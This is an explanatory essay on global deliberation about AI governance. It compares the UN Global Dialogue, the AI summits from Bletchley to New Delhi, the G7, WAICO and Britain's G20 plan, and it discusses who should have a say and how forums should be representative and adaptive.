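# Building lasting and representative global deliberation on AI: forums, monitoring and adaptive governance

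## What global deliberation on AI means and which forums exist

Global deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) is organised discussion across borders about what AI systems can do, whom they help or harm, and what rules should govern them. Governments do most of the talking, but companies, researchers and campaign groups join many of the meetings, and a few organisers have included members of the public chosen by lottery. Most of this activity is recent. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, after which many national governments and most multilateral organisations began producing AI policies.

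AI changes quickly between meetings of a global forum. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group, warned in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that its survey of existing arrangements would probably be out of date within months. It wanted governments to meet about AI twice a year, but the UN General Assembly chose to hold meetings once a year. The Assembly's new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. AI companies will replace their leading models in the ten months between these meetings, some of them more than once.

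The other difficulty is that many countries, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had no part in the principles and declarations that preceded the Dialogue.

### Deliberation and what resembles it

Deliberation is discussion in which participants give reasons, hear evidence and may change their views. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and it separates deliberation from several activities that look similar. Suppose the question is whether AI developers should have to report incidents, such as a model that helps an intruder break into a hospital's network.

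In deliberation, participants hear evidence, discuss their reasons, and may change their minds. For example, delegates considering a duty to report hear from a security engineer and a hospital manager. A company lawyer objects that public reports would help attackers, someone suggests a closed register, and a few people who had opposed any duty end up supporting a confidential one. In a negotiation, one government accepts a duty to report on condition that another drops its demand to inspect models, and neither changes its opinion. In a consultation, an official body publishes a draft rule, collects written comments from companies and campaigners, and then decides by itself. An opinion poll asks a thousand people for their views by telephone, though many of them have never thought about the question before.

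The Advisory Body proposed only that states share serious incidents voluntarily. Incident sharing also came up at talks France led among advanced economies in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Real meetings mix these activities. Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), asks whether having a say means expressing opinions, adding up votes or deliberating together, and, if all three, in what proportions. For an organiser, the number of participants settles part of the answer. The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries. If each spoke once for five minutes, the statements would take more than thirteen hours, leaving almost no time for replies in a two-day meeting. An exchange of reasons on that scale needs smaller groups or time between the annual sessions. The Center on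 International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), emphasises the time between sessions. It expects the months before the New York meeting to determine whether broad attendance leads to common understanding.

### Three senses of "representative"

A forum can be representative in three ways. It can give every state an equal voice, it can hear from every group that AI affects, such as translators, patients or parents, or its participants can mirror the world's population in gender, age and nationality. A forum can be representative in one of these ways and completely fail to be in another.

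For example, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs for 2027 is the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. At the UN it meets India, which has more than 1.4 billion, on formally equal terms, as the first sense requires. A group of a thousand people that mirrored the world's population would include nearly 180 from India and nobody from dozens of small states, almost certainly including Saint Kitts and Nevis. Better organisation could not make the Dialogue mirror the world's population, because it is an assembly of states.

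The Dialogue is harder to judge in the second sense. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants in Geneva, with more than 1,000 organisations besides the governments. Many organisations took part, but a trade association or a charity may not speak for the people whose interests it presents.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which supplies the Dialogue with evidence, fits none of the three. Its 40 experts come from every region of the world, but the United Nations says they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Their regional spread widens the panel's range of knowledge and experience, but they are not delegates for anyone.

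Some theorists want the third sense built into world institutions. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, describes the usual ideal as one person, one vote for everyone a decision affects, for example through a second UN chamber with seats in proportion to population. Most people in politics dismiss that as wildly unrealistic. Goodin replies that, within countries, reforms that widened the vote, such as Britain's Reform Acts, came very late in democratisation. If so, the lack of a world franchise today is weak evidence on whether more modest steps are worth taking first.

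### Who should have a say

The choice among these senses depends on who is entitled to take part in a given decision, a question philosophers call the boundary problem. The two main answers are the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone the decision affects, and the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must live under its rules.

The first principle appeals to people's wish to have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives (Warren, 2017, *The All Affected Interests Principle*). It gives a patient in Nairobi whose hospital runs on an American model a claim to be heard on a rule about incident reporting. The second principle, read narrowly, gives her no claim, because the rule binds developers, and Kerry and colleagues note that until the end of 2024 only a small number of countries and large companies could afford to build the most advanced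 models. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) starts from the wider view that AI affects everyone, so its development should arguably be under democratic control.

Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that neither principle holds as a general rule. In Robert Nozick's example, a rejected suitor is deeply affected by the answer to a marriage proposal but gets no vote on it. Defenders of the all-affected principle reply that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights. Valentini thinks this restriction is not enough. A university has the right to choose its own staff, and an appointment affects the whole department, yet the principle can't explain why a small committee with outside experts is sometimes a perfectly good way to make the choice.

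The all-subjected principle has its own problems. Andrić (2020) observes in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that its versions disagree on what "subjected" means. If it means being coerced, a burglar whom the police keep out of a flat should have had a vote on the matter. If it means being under someone's authority, pupils should help set their own exams. Valentini adds that the principle reaches much further than it first appears to. For example, American law forbids everyone on Earth to steal on American territory, including people who will never go there.

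The second principle has a further problem when applied to AI, because most of the international texts so far are voluntary. On a strict reading of the principle, a voluntary declaration subjects nobody to anything, so nobody would have a claim to help write it, even if companies later build their products around it. That seems wrong, because it would let a small group of governments escape the demand for wider participation simply by avoiding binding law.

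Valentini instead proposes asking, case by case, which feasible division of decision-making power best serves the values at stake. She also separates *who* decides from *how* they should decide, and finds the all-affected principle more plausible, though still imperfect, as an answer to the second question. Decision makers should usually weigh the interests of the people they affect, whether or not those people vote. Forum designers can use this distinction to let the patient in Nairobi give evidence on the reporting rule while leaving the decision to the governments that must enforce it.

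In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) call for institutions through which affected people can influence regulation, because control by a few powerful states and corporations may entrench existing hierarchies. Much of the disagreement over whether such institutions are needed is about how far governments will weigh the interests of people who can't vote them out.

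The answer may also depend on what the rule covers. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both principles unsatisfactory and argues that three things need settling together: where and to whom decisions apply, which issues are on the agenda, and who belongs to the deciding body. For example, outsiders have a fairly weak claim to join the vote when a few countries agree a reporting duty for their own companies, but a much stronger one when those countries set the terms on which everyone else may buy AI services.

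### Monitoring and adaptive governance

Monitoring means regularly tracking, by agreed methods, what AI systems can do, how people use them and what goes wrong. Adaptive governance means rules and institutions designed from the start to be reviewed and changed as evidence arrives. An adaptive version of the reporting rule would set a date for its review and name the body that may widen the definition of an incident when a new kind of failure appears.

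Because the technology changes quickly, each of the two needs the other. Kerry and colleagues point out that developers release models before anyone knows all their capabilities, and that those capabilities can grow when other firms train the models further on their own data. An inspection at launch misses capabilities that are discovered or added later. They therefore call for extensive and continuous monitoring by governments and outside experts as well as the companies.

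Waiting for better evidence is also risky. UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of the Scientific Panel's findings, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have enough. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, and hardly anyone tests whether they work. Adaptive rules don't remove the dilemma, but they make early mistakes less damaging, because a government that has planned a review can act on limited evidence and correct the rules later.

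### The forums in December 2026

| Forum | Who takes part | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Governments, companies and researchers, at a host country's invitation | Summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with Geneva to follow in June 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All UN member states and other organised participants; 40 independent experts | A yearly meeting and a yearly report that recommends no policies |
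| G7 | Seven large advanced economies | Ministerial statements and the Hiroshima AI Process |
| G20 | Large advanced and emerging economies | AI principles from 2019 |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | AI principles from 2019 and continuing policy work |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | A new intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai |

The forums overlap. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. The council of the Global Partnership on AI, whose meeting records the OECD publishes, met in New Delhi alongside the 2026 summit (GPAI, 2026).

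The newest body is the Chinese one. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 29 countries signed the body's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Global Dialogue opened. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference afterwards that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

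### The countries outside

In 2024 most countries had no such seat outside the UN. The Advisory Body checked which countries were party to seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN system: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries were party to all seven, 68 to some but not all, and 118 to none.

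Participation differed widely by region. All 29 countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group had joined at least one initiative, as had all but one of the 23 in the Eastern European Group. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 25 of 33 countries had joined none, along with 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 48 of 54 in Africa.

The figure of 118 is strong evidence of inequality among states but weaker evidence about populations. The 118 countries made up 61 per cent of UN members but had well under half of the world's people, since China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had all joined the G20 principles. The seven countries at the top are the G7 members, and no others could have scored full marks because the sample includes a G7 statement. The sample also leaves out the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

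Exclusion also affected which subjects were discussed. The Advisory Body found that major initiatives paid little attention to matters that some of the excluded regions cared about, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. It accepted that small groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting, but objected that they aren't enough, because a safety rule that covers only part of the world allows a race to the bottom elsewhere.

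Since then, the UN has set up a standing forum on AI, and 163 countries sent delegations to its first session in Geneva. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten African and twelve Asian countries are among that organization's founders. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout its 2026 talks, according to Brookings. None of these numbers can be subtracted from the 118, though. The Advisory Body's count was based on which countries had endorsed a text, while the Geneva figure is a count of attendance, and a government could attend without ever having endorsed a text.

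The agenda has also changed. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest of the co-chairs' summary from Geneva, lists unequal computing power, data and skills among four areas of emerging agreement. Two years earlier, the Advisory Body had found that access to computing power was largely missing from the major initiatives.

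## Choosing the forum and writing its mandate

Before governments can draft a rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, they have to decide where to raise the subject. They could take it to the United Nations or ask the host of the next AI summit to put it on the programme. They could also settle it among the few states whose companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or found a new organisation with others. Between February and July 2026, governments used all four routes to discuss AI.

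Whichever route they take, the forum needs a mandate that defines which issues it may take up and what it should produce. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) expect a mandate to carry more weight when the participating countries have explicitly agreed to it. They wrote the memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January, a month before the Paris summit, to advise governments on what the summits should become.

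### Four kinds of forum

| Kind of forum | Legitimacy | Speed | Expertise | Do the states and companies that build frontier AI attend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN body, such as the Global Dialogue | Strong: open to all 193 members | Slow: 21 months from decision to first session | Comes from the Scientific Panel | Yes, but the US sent only working-level officials |
| Host-led summit series | Depends on whom the host invites | Fast: company commitments within seven months of the first summit | Varies with the host | Yes, American and Chinese |
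| Small group, such as the G7 | Weak outside the group | Fast | Comes from member governments and invited companies | American companies yes, China no |
| New organisation, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all states, but no G7 or EU country has joined | One year from proposal to signature | No standing scientific body | China yes, the US no |

The process that gives the Global Dialogue its legitimacy also made it slow to set up. Governments decided to hold it in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They settled the terms eleven months later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The first session was held in July 2026. By contrast, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)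 in July 2025, and its founders signed the agreement a year later. One powerful sponsor can evidently move faster than 193 governments, but it probably also has more say over the text.

Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit open to everyone may lose focus and struggle to agree on anything, as large international institutions often do. A small group avoids that problem, but its members have to explain why they alone should write rules for a technology that people use everywhere.

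The weak point of host-led summits is their reliance on the host's expertise. The first hosts knew a good deal about the safety of advanced AI, but Velasco and colleagues doubted that later hosts would know as much. The Global Dialogue depends less on its chairs' knowledge because it has the Scientific Panel's annual report.

Companies tend to attend forums where heads of government are present. When France held the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders, which Brookings calls unprecedented. This gave seven governments direct access to most Western frontier AI companies, but not to the Chinese government, which isn't a G7 member.

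None of the four forums does well on every criterion, so the choice should depend on the task. Developers need to help write a common format for incident reports, and a handful of governments with their own testing institutes could probably draft one in months. Countries that lack computing power need to take part in deciding who gets access to it, even if the decision takes years.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

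The British government invited 27 countries, including China, and the European Union to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, ministers from all of these governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a statement about safety testing. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models.

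South Korea and Britain jointly organised the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, with the same participants and much the same format. Its main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed to by developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. The developers promised to put in place safety frameworks, which set out how a company assesses and manages the risks of its models, and to present them at the following summit. Velasco and colleagues call this the first agreement to bring together advanced AI companies from so many regions. The commitments were voluntary, and checking how far the companies kept them is a matter for follow-up between summits. But they specified who had to do what, and by when, which is unusual for a summit text.

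France changed the format for the Paris summit in February 2025, expecting more than 90 countries and adding subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice-president, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The two governments that had done most to start the series stayed out for different reasons, so it would have been hard to satisfy both with a single redraft.

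The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Heads of state and the chiefs of large technology companies attended, and investment announcements drew much of the attention. The New Delhi Declaration arranges cooperation under seven "chakras", or pillars, starting with human capital and wider access to AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It is voluntary and non-binding (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

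Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsements differ because governments kept joining. On 21 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsements, from 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then signed up, bringing the official total to 91 on 24 February (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still gave 91 in the second half of March. If the total includes only the original two organisations, 89 of the 91 endorsers are countries.

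The summits' stated subject shifted from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Some people who care about catastrophic risk see this as drift. It was also a correction towards access, which mattered to many of the countries left out of the early texts. The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Governments may sign more readily when a text commits them to less, but the guest lists also grew, and there have been too few summits to separate the two explanations.

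Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028. The gap between summits has grown each time, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The Geneva summit will open less than seven weeks after the Global Dialogue meets in New York, so the Swiss will have to decide what their summit can do that the UN meeting could not.

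### The Oxford memo on scope and participation

Velasco and colleagues saw the widening coming and set out three options for the scope of the series.

- Governance of advanced AI only. This continues the Bletchley approach and allows concentrated work on serious risks, but many countries may find it too negative.
- Advanced AI plus its opportunities. The summits would also discuss matters such as faster scientific discovery and fair access to the most capable systems. The memo finds a precedent in Seoul.
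- Advanced AI plus other topics. This was the French approach. It could take in cybersecurity or misinformation in general, whether or not the most capable systems make them worse.

The third option draws in many more technology companies, and the paper warned that this could entangle the summits in older disputes, such as how to regulate social media. It favoured keeping the summits focused on advanced AI, arguing that no other international forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all discussed AI, but as a broad subject.

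To keep that focus without shutting everyone else out, they proposed two tracks. Track 1 would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI. Its members would qualify by criteria such as national AI capability, authority over the companies that build the leading systems, concentration of expert talent, or developed regulation. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would bring together a much wider set of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

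The memo lists sixteen potential members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Track 1 can be criticized for excluding most of humanity. Its sixteen members, which include China and India, together have a little under half of the world's population. The exclusion is much starker by number of states. Even with every EU country represented through the Union, 156 of the UN's 193 members have no seat, including every country in Africa and Latin America. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria signed at Bletchley and would have lost their place in the main negotiation, as would Switzerland. Switzerland is due to host in 2027, but it would not have been eligible because the memo reserves hosting for Track 1 members.

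The proposal's answer to the charge of exclusivity is that a smaller group is more likely to reach agreements that someone can act on, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. Track 2 would also give those countries a place at the summits, governments would review the entry criteria periodically, and regular contact with the UN would add legitimacy.

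The first part of this reply is reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with the memo's own case for the series. If no other forum deals with the most capable systems, a country outside Track 1 has nowhere else to raise its concerns about them. The reply works only if such countries have little at stake in frontier AI, as opposed to AI in general. That is hard to believe of a country whose banks and hospitals run on a few foreign models it can't test. Track 2 isn't a good place to raise these concerns either, because its subject is opportunities, and a steering committee of Track 1 members could propose whom to invite.

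The memo's thirty authors include researchers from China, Canada and several European countries, which makes their agreement on a group containing both China and the United States more impressive, although not every author endorsed every recommendation. Two authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would gain a place in Track 1.

One modest fix would be to add a few regional seats to Track 1. The memo considers a similar "blended" model, with a core group and guests the host chooses, and notes that the two may come into conflict. Another fix would be to send Track 1's drafts to the Global Dialogue for comment before anyone signs them. This became possible only after the memo appeared, when the General Assembly set the Dialogue's terms.

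### What resolution 79/325 covers

The General Assembly adopted those terms on 26 August 2025. They describe the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons, with the wider aims of helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. They list seven topics:

- the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including skills and high-performance computing in developing countries;
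- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The list of topics is broad enough to cover almost any proposal. A delegate could raise incident reporting, for example, under safety, accountability or compatibility. That breadth helps every region find something it cares about, and the first topic partly fills the gap that Velasco and colleagues saw. But the list does not single out the most capable systems, so frontier AI has to share a session of at most two days with everything else.

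In practice, the two co-chairs choose each session's main topics, as the resolution allows. For Geneva, they grouped the seven topics into four themes: opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight. Neither open models nor the compatibility of national rules had its own theme. Anyone who wants a subject discussed in New York should therefore persuade the co-chairs well before May.

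The Dialogue's mandate requires little beyond a non-binding co-chairs' summary of each session. The 2027 co-chairs are also to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priority areas, to submit to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel continue on their present terms. Some participants in a July 2026 discussion organised by Brookings took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution calls for yearly sessions, but it sets venues only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves what follows to the review.

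It also confines both bodies to the non-military domain. This exclusion allows governments that would never discuss their weapons in an open forum to take part in talks about schools, hospitals and model testing. But the same general-purpose model can summarise medical records and help plan an air strike, and the Dialogue may formally consider only the first use. An incident in which an AI agent broke into a defence network would be at the edge of the Dialogue's mandate at best.

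Excluding a subject from a forum's mandate prevents the forum from deciding anything about it but doesn't stop speakers from raising it. The Geneva session was limited to civilian AI, but Secretary-General Guterres opened it with a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons. WAICO's founding agreement has a similar limit, but at its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official raised military AI and blamed American and Israeli use of the technology for the deaths of 168 schoolchildren, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

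### The United States, China and Britain

The American government objects to UN authority over AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of the technology. Under Resolution 79/325 the Dialogue cannot make rules or inspect anyone, so the objection is best read as a warning about what the forum might become. The United States did attend in Geneva at working level, and Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

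Washington puts more effort into groups it convenes itself. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten governments went further on 15 November, declaring the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour" and proposing five working groups, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports. The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

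Pax Silica is about who may buy and build, and it provides little room for deliberation. Participants in the July discussion at Brookings questioned what it had to offer without a public roadmap. They also noted that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Membership seems to be partly a way for those countries to guard against losing that access.

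China presents WAICO as an answer to the same worry about access. President Xi Jinping said it responded to the call of the Global South, Xinhua reported in July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam attended a further signing on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By China's count, the organisation grew from 29 founding members to 38 in its first four weeks, between mid-July and 12 August. It apparently gained none in the next three months, as the figure was still 38 on 9 November, when a foreign ministry spokesman announced that China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026).

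Сытник, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the agreement's terms. Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. This is formally more equal than the G7 or Track 1 of the Oxford plan. But the headquarters is in Shanghai, nothing obliges the chair to rotate among regions, and there is no independent scientific body, although the organisation plans to help align technical standards. It may accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals, with no cap per donor and no public register of payments. These gaps could let a dominant member steer the organisation's work without winning council votes.

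Some participants at Brookings called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, but ten African states were among the first signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* warns against dismissing it as theatre and argues that, even without formal authority, it can shape how countries use AI. Сытник gives a plausible reason: the UN can offer all its members a place to agree principles, but it doesn't supply chips, cloud computing or rights to models. WAICO offers training, joint projects and help in matching supply with demand. If members get computing time and trained engineers through it, they will also have a reason to follow its standards.

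Governments may soon have to choose between the two groups. Neither group's rules forbid joining both, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Washington has since drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one, but it was still a draft when the Kommersant column appeared. China has taken a softer line, and its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO before the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The two governments also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI on 26 September, in which nobody else has a say.

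Britain wants to use the G20, where both are members. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The plan, now called the Manchester Compact, is set for the G20 leaders' meeting in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*).

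The proposed mandate is narrow, close to the first of the Oxford options. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine but be kept from bad actors. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which would give those without a testing body immediate help.

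The first difficulty is timing. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the opening of the Compact review all come earlier, so Britain could try out parts of its text at each. The second difficulty is neutrality. About two weeks before Burnham set out the four guardrails, Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration, part of an effort to compete with China. China may still negotiate, but it has a reason to doubt Britain's impartiality as a broker.

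### Does a forum need both the United States and China?

Some people argue that a forum with neither the United States nor China is pointless, and they have good evidence to start from. According to the Scientific Panel's first report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. If other governments agreed on how developers must test a model during training, their agreement would miss nearly all the training that worries them. The experts at Brookings doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, and agreed that American engagement improves any forum's chances.

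By this measure, the absence of the United States does five times as much damage as the absence of China. But computing power is only a rough guide. Several firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or unavailable, so a forum without China would increasingly leave out systems that people outside China depend on.

Some evidence supports the opposite argument, that others can still set norms which the powers or their companies later adopt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the early summits, according to Velasco and colleagues. Participants at Brookings noted that Chinese AI law now includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the International AI Safety Report. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, draws on the same report for the incidents it covers, even though the federal government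 prefers voluntary measures. All three sets of rules apply to companies at or near the frontier.

These examples show that voluntary texts can make their way into law, but not that they would do so as readily if the United States or China had boycotted the meeting. Both countries were at Bletchley, which commissioned the report, and companies from both accepted the Seoul commitments. Paris comes closer to a test, because the United States refused to sign its statement, and that statement has no comparable record of appearing in later rules.

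If the United States or China stays out of a forum, what the forum can do probably depends on what its members control. The EU can set conditions that companies must meet to sell AI in its market. Any group of countries can agree on how to describe an incident, or buy only from developers that publish test results. But none of them can inspect a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without permission. Governments therefore shouldn't wait for both powers before agreeing on definitions, purchasing rules or help for countries without expertise, though they do need both to limit the training of the most dangerous systems.

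It helps if a mandate lets a state join later, or take part in one working group without endorsing the rest, because a refusal is then less final than it was in Paris. WAICO is formally open to all, but the United States would have to join an organisation based in Shanghai whose founding text it did not help write. The UN Dialogue requires much less of a reluctant state, which may be why the United States sent someone to Geneva at all.

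### Signs of a badly chosen mandate

A bad mandate usually becomes apparent at the second or third meeting, when organisers have to connect that meeting to earlier ones. In a host-led series, the warning sign is a subject that changes with the host's priorities, which Velasco and colleagues had already noticed after two summits. Some change is healthy, as the move towards access was, but not when the new subject displaces unfinished work. An organiser can check for this by looking on the next agenda for every item the last meeting left open. The G7 failed a similar test in 2026. In May, its ministers updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's scheme for companies to report on their risk management. The leaders' texts at Évian a month later didn't mention it.

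Duplicated agendas are easier to spot. In one week of July 2026, the Global Dialogue held a plenary on the AI divide in Geneva. A new commission of heads of state and company executives also met there for the first time that week and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority, while the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, a UN meeting on digital development, discussed related goals. A week later in Shanghai, WAICO's founders agreed to narrow the same divide. Overlap can be useful, since a proposal that fails in one forum may succeed in another, and some participants at Brookings saw the forums converging on a shared list of risks. But a small country's foreign ministry may have only two people to cover all these meetings. The mandates overlap too much if those two people give the same speech four times and no meeting uses what another has produced.

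When governments sign a declaration, readers can already tell whether it lacks follow-up by checking for a named actor, a task and a date. The Seoul commitments had all three, so anyone could count the companies that had brought a framework to Paris. The New Delhi Declaration has 91 endorsements but imposes no obligations on its endorsers. The Global Dialogue falls in between, because its co-chairs must deliver common understandings to a review with a known date, but the governments that agree to them take on no duty to act. The four guardrails for Manchester still lack most of these details. They call on developers to report incidents quickly, but Downing Street has not yet said to whom, within how many days, or what happens to a company that does not report.

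## Representing governments and organised groups

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one seat at the Global Dialogue, and companies, charities and universities can also take part. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, is a good case for studying how much influence this arrangement gives small countries and poorly funded organisations.

### From consultation to summary

The UN General Assembly set the format almost a year in advance. Sessions last up to two days, take place alongside other UN meetings, and alternate between Geneva and New York. Each must include a plenary for governments and stakeholders with a high-level governmental segment, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

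For Geneva these were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) dates their appointment to 31 October 2025, which explains why accounts of how long the preparation took differ. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives eight months, which fits the appointment date, while a UN press release reprinted by IT-Online gives six, counting from the first structured consultations in January.

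The consultations took place online, by region and by theme, and anyone could also send written comments until 30 April. The organisers received 1,532 submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Most countries that had joined none of the earlier AI initiatives are in those two regions, so the consultation reached places that those initiatives had missed.

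The co-chairs then assigned a government and a stakeholder to jointly lead each of the session's four themes. The programme had 12 official sessions. Monday began with speeches, the Panel's report and plenary statements, followed by two themes in the afternoon. The other two themes came on Tuesday morning, before more statements and a closing exchange called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September.

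### Capacity-building or safety first

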